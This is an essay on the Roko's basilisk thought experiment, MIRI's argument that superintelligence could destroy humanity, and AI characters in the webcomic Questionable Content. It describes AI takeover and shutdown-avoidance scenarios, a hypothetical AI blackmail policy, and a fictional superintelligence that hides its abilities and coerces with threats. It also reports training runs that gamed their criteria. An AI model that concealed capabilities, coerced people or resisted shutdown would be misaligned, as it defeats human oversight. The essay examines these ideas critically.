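# Roko Basilisk and other references to AI risk in Jeph Jacques's webcomic Questionable Content

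## The thought experiment and the comic

Roko Basilisk is an AI police officer in *Questionable Content*, a webcomic that Jeph Jacques has written and drawn since 2003. Her name comes from Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it.

A user named Roko first posted the thought experiment in July 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and that became central to the rationalist community and to early debate about the risks of AI. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. In the 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", David Langford gave the name to an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it, and on LessWrong the word came to mean an idea that harms whoever hears it. Such an idea is a kind of information hazard, which is true or plausible information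 that can harm people by being known. Information hazards range from something that sets off one person's anxiety disorder to instructions for making a dangerous technology, which are a hazard for a whole society.

### How the argument runs

The poster Roko began with a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, should aim for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. He called this goal coherent extrapolated volition. An AI with that goal could do much good, so it would prefer to have existed sooner.

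A future AI can affect people living now if they can work out how it will behave. If they foresee that it will punish everyone who understood what was at stake and held back, some of them will help out of fear, and the AI will arrive earlier. The poster Roko argued that even a benevolent AI might therefore adopt a policy of punishment. He was describing what could follow a good Singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans and changes the world faster than people can follow. In his version, the AI might punish people who knew about threats to humanity's survival and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. He granted that this was unjust, but thought it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". In later retellings, the AI usually punishes anyone who knew of it and did not help to build it.

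The danger in hearing the argument arises because a threat can only influence someone who knows about it. The AI would have no reason to punish a person who never thought about it, since the punishment would not have changed anything that person did. Someone who has followed the reasoning can picture the AI and its threat, so the AI would have a reason to threaten them.

### The decision theory behind it

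The poster Roko took the idea of a threat that works backwards in time from Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. LessWrong's wiki article on the basilisk explains the background with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, each player treats the other's choice as independent of their own. Defecting then pays better whatever the other player does ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing), so both defect and each gets $1.

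If the two players are exact copies of each other, they will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory to get cases like this right. An agent that follows it takes into account that an accurate copy or simulation of itself will make the same decision, even when neither decision causes the other. Two such agents can cooperate without any contact if each knows the other reasons this way.

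They can also be far apart in time, which seems to make blackmail possible. Call the earlier person Alice and the later AI Bob. Alice somehow has Bob's complete source code, and she can read in it that he will treat her well if she leaves him a large sum of money and badly if she does not. Bob does not exist yet, but if Alice is certain that he will, she has a reason to pay. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would be harmless, because he would regard her decision as already made, and Alice could see that in his code. If he followed timeless decision theory, he might reason that Alice in effect has a copy of him in her head, so by being an AI that punishes, he would make sure that she saw one.

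### Why most readers rejected it

The usual objection was that the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat, because punishing people after it exists can't change when it was built. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI would arrive in 2060 if people ignored the threat and in 2055 if enough of them gave in. If it values each year of earlier existence at 100 points, the threat could gain it 500 points. But once it exists, punishing the remaining holdouts would gain it nothing and use up computing power worth 10 points.

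| | People ignored the threat (AI arrives in 2060) | People gave in (AI arrives in 2055) |
|---|---|---|
| AI punishes the holdouts | −10 | 490 |
| AI leaves them alone | 0 | 500 |

The AI's date of creation is fixed before it can do anything, so punishing people will not move it from one column of the table to the other. In either column, it gets 10 more points by leaving them alone.

To escape this, the argument has to compare policies instead of single acts. If people in the past could tell whether the AI was committed to punishing, an AI with that commitment would end up with 490 points and an AI without it would end up with 0. Even poor foresight could be enough. With these numbers, the commitment is worthwhile once it raises the chance of people giving in by more than 2 percentage points, since 2 percent of 500 is 10. The objection that punishing lowers the AI's score is therefore fairly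 weak on its own. Much depends on whether what the AI will really do has any link to what people today expect it to do.

Yudkowsky argued in a Reddit thread in 2014 that there is no such link. The AI would do best to bluff, so that people believed the threat and complied, and then save the 500 in the table by not carrying it out. To rule out a bluff, Alice would need very strong knowledge of how Bob works. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, had that knowledge, even if they were trying to get themselves blackmailed. People can imagine a vengeful AI, but they would imagine it the same way if the real one turned out to be merciful, so the real one gains nothing by being vengeful.

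Alice can also break the link herself by resolving never to give in. If she will ignore the threat whatever she foresees, only the left-hand column is open to Bob, and punishing her is a pure loss. Yudkowsky has described a milder form of this strategy for a different problem, in which someone demands $6 when a fair share would be $5, and threatens to leave both sides with nothing if refused. Yudkowsky would accept slightly less than five times in six, so that the demand brings in less on average than the fair $5.

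None of this is a proof, since, as LessWrong's article acknowledges, nobody has formally solved the problem of blackmail between agents of this kind. Nor has anybody shown that an agent following timeless decision theory would give in to blackmail, and if it would, that would be a reason to think the theory is wrong. Yudkowsky also objected on moral grounds that torture and blackmail go against common human values, so an AI that used them could hardly count as friendly.

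### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky's first response had been much less patient. Roko had mentioned in his post that someone at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky called him an idiot and told readers, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give an AI a motive to carry out the blackmail. Then he deleted the post and all its comments and banned the subject from the forum. The ban lasted five years.

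The ban had the opposite of its intended effect. Other websites took up the topic, and for several years the main source on it was RationalWiki, whose editors had trouble following the original reasoning. LessWrong's users could not explain their views on their own forum. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never believed the argument. He was shocked that the poster, Roko, who thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured, had promptly posted it in public. Yudkowsky considered Roko's version obviously wrong but feared that some unknown variant might work. Since no reader could benefit from knowing any of them, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He also called his own outburst foolish. His explanation fits his 2010 comment reasonably well, since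 even then he doubted that anyone knew enough about a future AI to be at risk. But in that comment he also wrote of "a genuinely dangerous thought", and it is easy to see how readers concluded that he believed in the threat.

This easily led to the common but mistaken belief that LessWrong as a whole accepted Roko's basilisk. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Rob Bensinger points out that other commenters promptly rejected the argument. Roko wanted to show that nobody should build the AI Yudkowsky had in mind, because it would torture people. He was not trying to frighten people into donating. When a commenter objected that such threats would bring an angry mob to the institute's gates sooner than money, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks".

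Some people were clearly upset. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler writes of "uproar and anxiety" on the forum and treats the expectation of such an AI as a case of implicit religion, a secular commitment that takes a religious form. It is harder to say how many people were upset. The LessWrong user Gwern reported that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously. Gwern and Bensinger were both defending their own community, so they were not quite neutral, but according to LessWrong's article, the critics had cited no evidence of wider belief apart from the moderation itself.

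### The catastrophe argument

Yudkowsky does expect superintelligence to be deadly, but for reasons unrelated to the basilisk. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that a superintelligence with goals unlike ours would probably destroy or disempower humanity, even without malice. The argument starts from the claim that AI progress will not stop at human ability. To carry out long and difficult projects, an AI has to pursue its goals persistently and find ways round obstacles. Current training methods shape an AI's visible behaviour but cannot reliably give it the goals its developers intended, so a superintelligence would very likely end up with different ones. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI has more resources and control and nobody can switch it off. Humans might get in the way, and they need air, water and sunlight that the AI could put to other uses. MIRI compares humanity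 to crabgrass on a construction site. Its research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

MIRI expects a superintelligence to be as indifferent to people as the chess program Stockfish is to the pieces it captures. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The AI in Roko's basilisk, by contrast, cares so much about human welfare that it tortures people for delaying its arrival, but it spares those who never heard of it. In the catastrophe argument, it makes no difference who helped or who knew, and proponents spread the argument as widely as they can. In September 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) offered 1,000 free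 electronic copies of the book of the same name. The catastrophe argument also does not rely on timeless decision theory, so refuting the basilisk does not refute it.

Some people who worry about AI still criticize *The Problem*. In the comments on LessWrong's copy, one of them objected that the text relies on AI surpassing human ability very quickly. This commenter thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if AI first spent three years at roughly human level. A defender of the text compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. Even if the dragon grows slowly, what people learn while it is harmless must still work the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down.

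Humanlike AIs do not greatly reassure the argument's proponents. The page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book warns that even an AI with many humanlike preferences would probably not turn out well for people.

### The comic

Jeph Jacques, an American musician and comics artist born in 1980 who now lives in Canada, posted the first four strips of *Questionable Content* together on 1 August 2003, according to The Daily Illini's *romance robots and indie rock an interview with jeph jacques* (2011). He describes the comic as "an internet comic strip about friendship, romance, and robots", and its AIs have many humanlike preferences. It has appeared every weekday since September 2004, with occasional gaps and guest artists.

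*Questionable Content* began with Marten, a young indie rock fan, and Pintsize, his AnthroPC (the comic's early term for a small companion robot housing a sentient AI). The cast has since grown a great deal. SF Encyclopedia's *Jacques, Jeph* describes the setting as an alternate present-day Northampton, Massachusetts, where some AIs live in tablet-like boxes with little arms and legs and others have robot bodies or closely humanoid ones, mostly in pastel colours. They mix freely with humans in a coffee house, a bakery, a police station and a robot repair workshop. Marten's best friend Faye runs a repair shop with her romantic partner Bubbles, a former combat robot. The tone is mostly that of a comic soap opera, though Jacques has also taken up grim subjects such as robot slavery.

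Hardly anyone in the strip finds the robots remarkable, and Jacques noted in 2005 that his readers also tended to take them for granted. The comic was still running on 25 November 2026, when the newest strip on its website was #5968, *In Her Clutches*.

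## Roko Basilisk, a police officer named after a threat

Roko is a humanoid AI who starts as a police officer and later runs a nonprofit for other AIs. Most of the strips exist only as images, so the written record of her career comes mainly from fan wikis and readers' discussions.

### From the police to a nonprofit

As an officer, Roko investigated an illegal robot-fighting ring run by the criminal robot Corpse Witch. Bubbles was the enforcer, and Faye repaired the fighters. The fights were less deadly than they sound. A poster in the Straight Dope message board thread *a new questionable content (webcomic) thread open spoilers tho* explains that a small, tough module holds an AI's personality and memory, so an AI can lose one body and carry on in another. Two fighters who had badly damaged each other could chat happily afterwards. According to the fan-run Questionable Content Wiki, the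 far more powerful AI Yay Newfriend helped Roko's investigation and confronted Corpse Witch in #3412, *Hello Again*, and #3413, *Having Fun*.

Roko is strait-laced but has an embarrassing attachment to bread. Skiffy & Fanty's *Comics Review* introduces her as "bread fetishist cop Roko Basilisk". Posters in the Straight Dope thread remember her as Pintsize's date and as the victim of flying toast. One poster complained that Jacques keeps introducing abrasive women and then making them cuddly and insecure, and predicted the same for "the AI cop". Roko did become much less secure, but she also became more willing to quarrel with institutions.

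She decided to leave the police in #3838, *Self-Indulgence*. A reader in another Straight Dope thread from early 2020, *I don't quite get today's "Questionable Content" strip*, recalls that she quit over the treatment of ex-convicts. In #3884, *Oversharing*, she had a slightly embarrassing job interview with Beepatrice, a robot who works at a nonprofit for AIs and tests sex toys as her day job. Questionable Content Wiki's *AI rights nonprofit* lists at least three employees and says they all have other work because the pay is so low. One of them, Nelson, appears to have been employee of the month nine times in a row.

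By #3920, *Crowd Goes Wild*, Roko had a new body because Crushbot, a huge, gentle but clumsy robot, had crushed her old one. Her mind survived, and she woke up in virtual reality. There she met Lemon, an AI therapist who was out of practice with ordinary AIs. Most of Lemon's clients run nuclear power stations and other scientific installations, and they tend to get lonely and depressed. Roko's friend Melon, who is Lemon's sister, sat in the server room and sang "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" to the tune of "Bohemian Rhapsody" to comfort Roko. According to TV Tropes' *Questionable Content Other Characters*, Roko hurried into a new body so that nobody else would have to listen.

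Roko's new body did not feel like hers. SF Encyclopedia describes her condition as identity dysphoria, and it lasted a long time. In #3923, *Motivations*, Yay refused to cure it by editing her mind. In #4110, *A Game Of Skill*, about nine months after readers saw the new body (at five strips a week), she had a dissociative episode, a feeling of being cut off from herself or her surroundings, during a game of Jenga. Her friends' help was odd but fairly effective. Melon once claimed to feel uncomfortable without knowing why and asked Roko to explain it, which got Roko to talk through her own episode. Lemon tried guided meditation and a vial of strong-smelling goo from a dumpster.

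Other AIs in the strip change bodies with much less trouble. Beepatrice is on her third (#3952, *Days Since Accident: 0*). In *Questionable Content XVIII* (2022), a discussion on the Giant in the Playground forum, one reader attributed the difference to what a body means to each AI: Melon is careless with hers, Bubbles values hers as a link to a past she cannot remember, and Roko finds changing bodies "hugely intimate". The module that saved Roko's life preserved her memories and personality, but she did not feel at home in her new body.

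She kept working through all this. Her main case was May, an ex-convict whose cheap body kept breaking down, and she and Beepatrice managed to help May around #4035, *Assist Mode*. Between #4207, *Upward Mobility*, and #4210, *Out Of Hibernation*, Beepatrice persuaded Roko to take over as head of the nonprofit. Beepatrice had inherited the job when the original boss abruptly quit and, according to Questionable Content Wiki, had never wanted it.

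### Roko and the AI in the thought experiment

Roko differs from the AI in Roko's basilisk in almost every way, but no character in the strip is known to have compared them. Some of the differences are part of her story, and others occur only to readers who know the thought experiment.

The imagined AI can reach anyone who ever failed it, whereas Roko lost her body to a clumsy robot and got another through insurance. Jacques also contrasts her with a powerful AI in the strip, Yay. In a conversation that TV Tropes transcribes, Yay tells her, "Miss Basilisk, we ... struggle with the concept of ethics", since ethics can seem pointless to anyone so powerful. It is a good joke for readers who know the thought experiment, because the AI closest to the basilisk in power is using that name for a former police officer who needs help.

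Jacques himself contrasts punishing with helping. Roko gave up a job that involves catching people for punishment because of what happens to AIs after they have served their sentences. She wants ex-convicts to have decent bodies and basic repairs so that they get a fair start, and she cites figures on how often they reoffend. Her reasoning partly resembles the usual objection to Roko's basilisk, that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people. Hardship after prison likewise does harm without any benefit if it drives people back to crime.

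One poster in the *I don't quite get today's "Questionable Content" strip* thread objected to Roko's campaign by considering the policy instead of the single case, as a defender of the basilisk might. The poster argued that other AIs need money or a generous friend to get a humanlike body, so giving felons one free would hardly discourage felonies. This objection seems weak, because few AIs would risk prison for the merely functional body Roko is asking for. The poster's stronger objection was that she fought only for ex-convicts, when AIs who had never robbed anyone could not afford good bodies either. Another reader answered that May and Roko see a working body as a right that nobody should need charity or a rich patron to get. But if it is a right, every AI should have it, so this answer partly supports the poster's objection.

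The character Roko demands no one's money and works for low pay, whereas the AI that the poster Roko imagined might demand all of a person's disposable income. This contrast is a reader's interpretation. Many people in the strip have badly paid jobs, and nothing suggests that Jacques meant hers as a comment on the thought experiment.

Roko comes closest to the basilisk's methods in a later case against a local firm, when Yay offered to dig up dirt on the firm to give her leverage and she said no. The AI in the thought experiment is a blackmailer, so the character named after it was refusing to do something like blackmail. This was an obvious place for Jacques to play on the name, but his comment on the strip was a joke that Yay rather enjoyed being bossed about by Roko. This is weak evidence that he did not have the thought experiment in mind when he wrote her later stories.

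The basilisk argument depends on an AI that works out which policy best serves its goals and then sticks to it. Roko, by contrast, has feelings that she did not choose and cannot reason away. She loves bread, is distressed in her new body, and faints at the sight of her own inner parts, a reaction she calls psychosomatic. Jacques draws a good deal of comedy and some sadness from these feelings. He leaves their cause unexplained, and his readers have argued about it.

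### Why an AI might love bread

On 16 May 2018 a data scientist with the username AlliedToasters started a thread on the comic's forum called *On AI Identity in the QC-verse*. The post disagreed with readers who thought that configuration files or "core programming" might fix the personalities of the strip's AIs. The best results in AI research at the time came from neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the program's output fits the training examples. Two networks with the same training data and settings can still behave differently because they started from different random numbers. AlliedToasters (2018) suggested that the AIs in the comic might get their personalities this way, and might keep changing as they picked up the behaviour of people around them.

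Another poster, Morituri, who worked in the same field, applied the idea to Roko's feelings about bread. A system trained to respond correctly to the inputs its developers care about can also acquire a quirky response to an input nobody was paying attention to, and nobody may ever find out why. Morituri imagined Roko studying criminal psychology and learning how criminals regret missed opportunities. By the time she has mastered the subject, she also has unexpected feelings about bread, though she does not know it yet. Morituri had seen comparable things at work.

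Others offered variations. Dandi Andi, who was not a specialist, recalled May's suggestion that AIs on a server would probably never think about sex, but would start to if they had humanlike bodies and lived among people who talked about it constantly. On this view, all contact with humans adds training data. BenRG thought Roko's fainting might be a reflex fixed when her mind first formed. Thrudd preferred to think that a useful routine had received an input nobody planned for. As awgiedawgie pointed out, people who faint at the sight of blood usually can't explain why either.

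All this is speculation about fictional machines, and AlliedToasters soon conceded that it might not define the characters very well. In the comic the Singularity has already happened, so later AIs might have been built by other AIs and be beyond human understanding. Posters also agreed that even the characters do not know how AI minds arise. But the general point that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for is true of real systems.

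Roko's basilisk works only if people today can be sure that a future AI isn't bluffing. Morituri warned that "you absolutely DON'T KNOW what a given run will come up with", referring to existing systems that their makers could inspect. If engineers cannot predict that an AI will be fond of bread, nobody can be confident how an AI decades away would treat people who ignored it.

The same observation supports the catastrophe argument's premise that training cannot reliably give an AI the intended goals. In the same post, Morituri described training runs that satisfied the stated criteria without producing anything of value, so the developers had to correct the criteria. An AI with a stray love of bread is funny because bread is harmless and Roko is no stronger than her neighbours. MIRI fears a superintelligence with an equally accidental goal and no particular concern for people. The thread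 plausibly explains how Roko came to be so endearing, but the same process could also produce something dangerous.

Morituri, who took that danger seriously, claimed later in the thread that researchers understood consciousness well enough to build it with powerful enough hardware, and that this was why people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were urging caution. The claim about consciousness went far beyond what specialists agreed on, and Dandi Andi had already argued the opposite. A school of fish can form when each fish keeps a certain distance from the others, but nobody would guess this from watching a single fish. Consciousness might be just as hard to predict from its parts. An AI could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, so the case for caution does not depend on who was right.

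### What is known about the name

Jacques does not appear to have explained Roko's name in public, and no known strip has a character explain it or joke about its origin. He does sometimes comment on small details, for example telling readers on Twitter that Yay has rounded speech balloons because of a more sophisticated voice system. The allusion is almost certainly deliberate, since "Roko" and "Basilisk" are very unlikely to have been paired by chance, but what he meant by it is undocumented.

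Jacques most likely chose the name because he thought it was funny. His robots have names such as Melon, Lemon and Beepatrice, and the nonprofit shares its floor with the Uncanine Valley Robotic Pet Adoption Agency, a pun on the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at figures that look almost human. He also jokes about other famous AIs in the titles of #3239, *Skynet Is Bullshit*, which refers to the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, and #4185, *Clippy 2.0*, which refers to Microsoft's unpopular paperclip assistant. He may also have wanted to make fun of Roko's basilisk by giving its name to someone decent and fallible. Her character fits both explanations equally well.

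The name also combines the inventor of the thought experiment with his invention. In some ways the character resembles the inventor more than the invention. The poster Roko objected to an AI that was supposed to be good but would torture people, and the police officer objected to a justice system that went on harming people after their sentences. The resemblance is probably a coincidence. Readers who have never heard of LessWrong can still follow her whole story.

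The Canadian musician Grimes had made a joke on the same name in 2015, and her intention is on record. Her video for "Flesh Without Blood", released on 26 October that year, features a character named Rococo Basilisk, which combines the thought experiment with the ornate 18th-century style. According to *Roko's Basilisk*, a meme.com article, Grimes told the music outlet Fuse that the character was "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" and was also rather like Marie Antoinette. Elon Musk later looked up the same pun and found that Grimes had already made it, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*.

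Grimes's joke depends on the threat, because her character is the AI's victim and dresses as a doomed queen. Jacques gives the AI's name to a character who doesn't torture anyone and isn't harmed by a vengeful machine. Roko's worst injury comes from an accident, and the far more powerful AI in her life keeps checking on her.

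## Yay Newfriend, a hidden superintelligence that wants friends

The strip's nearest equivalent to a feared superintelligence is Yay Newfriend, a single AI who runs several bodies at once and says "we". The bodies are identical, with pale skin, short dark hair and red eyes with pupils like a cat's. Yay had no name when they first appeared in #3391, *Sit If You Dare*, and Jacques called them Spookybot in his comments. They took their current name around #4042, *A Rose By Any Other Name*, after Melon greeted them with "Yay! New friend!" TV Tropes describes the name as an apparent nod to the Culture, Iain M. Banks's series of novels in which vastly powerful AIs give themselves joking names.

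### The rescue of Bubbles

Yay's first act in the strip was to help Bubbles, the enforcer at Corpse Witch's robot-fighting ring. Corpse Witch was supposedly storing some of Bubbles's memories in encrypted form, which gave her a hold over Bubbles. Readers in the *I don't quite get today's "Questionable Content" strip* thread understood them to be memories of Bubbles's old squadron. They also recalled that Faye had lost her job at the ring for punching Corpse Witch over a threat to torture May.

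Then a stranger in a dark suit appeared from nowhere, claimed to be "a sympathetic party" and offered to recover the memories for free. The stranger, Yay, said of androids, "We're what wakes them up screaming," alluding to the title of Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* Bubbles told Faye that anyone so powerful could hurt her without pretending to help or asking her permission. Yay pointed out that they might get some sick satisfaction from pretending. The objection was fair, since Yay might want to deceive Bubbles even without needing to.

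Bubbles accepted the offer anyway. Yay recruited Emily, a barista at the coffee house, to enter Bubbles's mind through a virtual environment. According to TV Tropes, it looked like an impossibly tall room with doors sticking out of the walls, each representing a block of data. Emily's tools represented programs: a map for a search engine, a comically large key for the decryption program, and a pop-gun for a program to delete a giant monster that Corpse Witch had left as a precaution. The room that should have held the memories was empty. Corpse Witch had deleted them and put kill codes in their place.

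Yay could not bring the memories back. They gently reminded Bubbles that she had friends to support her, and then went after Corpse Witch. Bubbles had already decided to spare her, which impressed Yay enough to change their plan. They let Corpse Witch choose between turning herself in, confessing and accepting whatever sentence she got, or spending eternity in Yay's "tender mercies". Yay gave her a sample of the second option against her will, which Jacques did not show, and this helped her decide. According to Questionable Content Wiki, Faye and Bubbles opened their repair shop, Union Robotics, after Corpse Witch's arrest. Yay handed the fighting ring to a robot named Jeremy, who reopened it legally.

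This ultimatum is the closest the strip comes to Roko's basilisk, since a superintelligence threatens someone with endless torment unless she does what it wants. The usual objections to the thought experiment would not have helped Corpse Witch, who was face to face with Yay, had felt a sample of the torment, and could still change what she did next. Yay also claims never to lie, and TV Tropes' contributors have not caught Yay in a lie. The threat worked, so nobody knows whether Yay would have tormented her forever. But unlike the AI in the thought experiment, Yay was threatening a criminal over harm she had done to someone else.

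### Two billion dollars and one principle

Yay can put humans to sleep by touching them and pull other AIs into a private void to talk. They can call up a person's entire online history, and they say they are more powerful than Station, the AI that runs a space station. In #3407, *Faye Has Lots Of Questions*, Bubbles compares the world of AIs to a coral reef and Yay to *Architeuthis*, the giant squid. Yet Yay turns out to be only two years old, and is so self-conscious about it that they blush and protest that AI ages do not map onto human ones. Momo, another of the strip's AIs, supports their point, being about three with the outlook of a young adult.

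Yay's most striking show of power was giving two billion dollars to charity during a conversation with Roko, around #4036, *Easy Peasy*. They had dropped in on her after she and Beepatrice managed to help May. According to the Questionable Content Wiki, Yay can move such sums through the world's banks instantly, apparently without any authority noticing, and in #4037, *Whatever It Takes*, they monitored the beneficiaries' reactions in real time. The gift presumably did a lot of good, but it also means that one unaccountable AI can redirect a fortune on a whim.

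Money and property mean little to Yay. They told Roko that if they stood for any principle, it was that nobody must violate the sanctity of the mind, "not even for benevolent reasons". This was why they had come to help Bubbles, and why they would not edit away Roko's distress in her new body. Without that edit, her trouble lasted for months. When she dissociated during the game of Jenga, Yay helped her go to sleep without altering her mind.

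It is unclear exactly what the principle forbids. Yay found directly editing an AI's mind "unnerving" but still gave Emily the tools to do it to Bubbles. Perhaps the difference is that Emily was removing something an intruder had put there, whereas a cure for Roko would have altered Roko herself. The threat against Corpse Witch is harder to explain. The principle may forbid rewriting a mind but not tormenting it, or Yay may make an exception for people who have broken the principle themselves. Either way, it protects minds less than Yay's solemn statement of it suggests.

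### How Yay learned about privacy

Yay's other limits come from friendship, which they were very bad at to start with. They kept visiting Roko and being enigmatic and annoying, and eventually admitted that they came because she was fun to be around. Roko realized with some astonishment that they had never made a friend before. Yay had stayed almost completely off the grid to remain hidden, and later confessed to Aurelia, a motherly woman, that this had made them terribly lonely.

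Roko objected to Yay's snooping. TV Tropes explains that Yay is nosy by nature but also has extremely powerful senses that they cannot turn off. This had never mattered to them while they had no close relationships. Questionable Content Wiki credits Roko and Aurelia with giving Yay some further sense of right and wrong, especially respect for other people's privacy.

Yay only partly learned the lesson. They rented a recharging pod in Roko's building in #4183, *Welcome To The Neighborhood*. Later, Yay could hear her neighbour Elliot pacing in his apartment (#4372, *Yay, Hello*) and told him they did not need the door code to get in (#4375, *Beyond The Threshold*). In #4570, *Hair Cleanup*, they claimed to know from seismometers that nobody in the building was having sex. Still, they seem to want to behave better. Yay used to enjoy being a jerk, but they are now so embarrassed about their sinister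 first appearance that they play down the good they did for Bubbles.

People have also stopped being afraid of Yay. After playing with Elliot's cat, Hercules, for twenty minutes, Yay tried out their most frightening smile on Elliot, who kindly told them it was almost a little scary. Cosmo, who thought Yay was kidnapping Aurelia, pulled down the back of Yay's shorts. These scenes are funny because Yay could easily overpower everyone in them but cares what they think.

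### "Skynet Is Bullshit"

About 150 strips before Yay first appeared, Bubbles explained why nobody needed to worry about an AI like them. In #3239, *Skynet Is Bullshit*, she said that an AI's consciousness does not spread across networks of processors. If that is true, no AI can become a networked machine like Skynet, because each has one mind in one place, where somebody can find it, arrest it or switch it off.

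Other things readers had learned made this easy to believe. Each robot fighter kept its personality and memories in a single module. Momo had explained that most of her processing power went on keeping her sentient, so she experienced time just as humans do. TV Tropes notes that the strip's big AIs are an exception, with minds too alien to translate into human terms and human-level thinking as a mere subroutine. But these AIs have little to do with the main characters' daily lives.

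In #4041, *Some Theories Confirmed*, Yay called the claim about networks a misconception. Yay's bodies are nodes of one mind, and it suits Yay that people think this is impossible. Bubbles seems to have sincerely repeated what AIs generally believed, and the belief helped conceal the most powerful AI any of the characters had met.

This complicates Yay's reputation for honesty. Questionable Content Wiki describes the misconception as "maintained to their advantage", which leaves open whether Yay spread it or only let it stand. If they only let it stand, they can still say that they never lie. An AI can keep a society misinformed about what AIs can do without making a false statement itself, as long as other people keep repeating the misconception.

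Some people who worry about AI take Skynet more seriously than the strip's title does. Sammy Martin defended it in a comment on lsusr's *Interview with Skynet* (2021), a joke interview on LessWrong for which the language model GPT-3 wrote Skynet's answers. Martin argued that Skynet's story is a standard case of a badly chosen goal, though people mock Skynet for being malevolent without a reason. In Martin's account, its makers trained it to defend itself from attack at all costs. On faster hardware it became much better at long-term planning, realized that its operators would try to shut it down, and struck first. This version doesn't require a mind that spreads across a network, so a fast enough AI in a single building might still have been dangerous even if Bubbles was right about networks.

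Yay makes the comic less comforting than it may first appear. Fanlore's *Questionable Content*, a page on a wiki about fan culture, describes a world where "AI problems have been cracked" and intelligent robots have not made a huge difference to society, though it also mentions hints of major changes elsewhere. Most of the characters seem to see their world in much the same way. They thought they were safe because an AI like Yay could not exist, but Yay did exist and meant them no harm. Since Yay could stay hidden, the characters have no obvious way to rule out another such AI with worse intentions.

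The comic's Singularity also went well because of what the AIs happened to want, and nobody had to defeat or control them. TV Tropes pages differ on when it took place. One puts it just before #1777 and says that the new supercomputers' effects stayed contained because they still liked humans. Another, *A.I. Is a Crapshoot in Webcomics*, puts it before the comic began and says that humanity got a "friendly" AI that only wanted to talk and found dolphins really creepy.

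### "Clippy 2.0" and other jokes about dangerous AI

The title of #4185, *Clippy 2.0*, could refer to Microsoft's Clippy, which offered office workers help they had not asked for. It could also refer to LessWrong's Clippy, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything, including people, into them. That AI is a popular illustration of the catastrophe argument. Jacques may well know the second meaning, since he named a character Roko Basilisk.

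The available information about the strip supports only the comparison to Microsoft's assistant. Yay claims in it to have a "remote dog-sensing suite" that can determine the location, breed and current activities of dogs in other buildings. Yay is much like the assistant in volunteering this sort of information, and nothing suggests that the strip mentions paperclips. Yay is also an unlikely paperclip maximizer, since they have too many interests and want other beings around to share them with.

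Several other jokes are about dangerous AI. TV Tropes reports that the robots have indefinitely postponed their war against humanity, mostly because they realized that winning would put them in charge, and nobody wanted the responsibility. Leda, an AI who used to run on a nuclear missile submarine, says that nobody deleted the launch codes when she moved into a civilian body, and her eyes turn red as she says it. Another AI turned to theft, hoping to buy a fighter jet to upload into.

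The joke about the robot war contradicts the catastrophe argument that control is useful for almost any goal, because the strip's robots see control as a chore. That makes sense for AIs who mainly want jobs, friends and hobbies, but an AI with a large project that humans might obstruct would still have a reason to seek control. Leda's joke is less comforting because everyone is relying on her to have no interest in using the codes, much as they rely on Yay.

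### Yay and the catastrophe argument

Yay meets most of the conditions that worry MIRI. They are far more capable than the humans and ordinary AIs around them, their values are strange, and nobody oversees them. No character can say for certain who made them or how they became so powerful, and Yay's only comment on this is that people do not want to know. Yay says threats of violence against them "wouldn't work".

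Yay also does part of what the argument predicts. MIRI expects almost any powerful AI to avoid being switched off, and Yay has gone to great lengths to stay hidden, which has left them lonely. The argument also predicts that such an AI will gather resources, which seems to fit Yay less well because they give away billions. But an AI that can move money at will does not need to hoard it. Yay loses very little by giving some away, so the gifts are weak evidence that they would accept a limit on their power.

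The argument fails in Yay's case because they enjoy dogs, gossip and Roko's company, all of which require a world with people in it. Their one firm principle also rules out the disaster in which a well-meaning AI makes everyone happy by rewiring their minds. It would do much less to stop an AI from watching everybody, taking over their property or blackmailing their governments. Yay has already shown some interest in such methods by offering Roko compromising information, which Roko turned down.

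Nobody knows why Yay has this principle. Posters in AlliedToasters' thread supposed that Roko's love of bread arose by accident. If Yay's principle did too, an equally powerful AI could easily have turned out without it.

A more hopeful view is that Yay began with one principle and learned others from their friends, so perhaps a powerful AI does not need perfect values from the start. This is the comic's most interesting case against the catastrophe argument, but it assumes that the AI already cares what its friends think. Yay cared what Roko thought, so she could teach them to respect privacy. An AI that did not care would learn from the same complaints only to hide its snooping better.

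Even Yay's affection carries some risk. After Faye repaired Roko's knee and gave it a quick kiss, Yay became extremely jealous. Jacques treats this as a joke, and it is harmless because Yay is fond of both women. But if Yay had wanted to hurt Faye, nobody in the strip could have stopped them.

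## Friendly AIs in an unfair society

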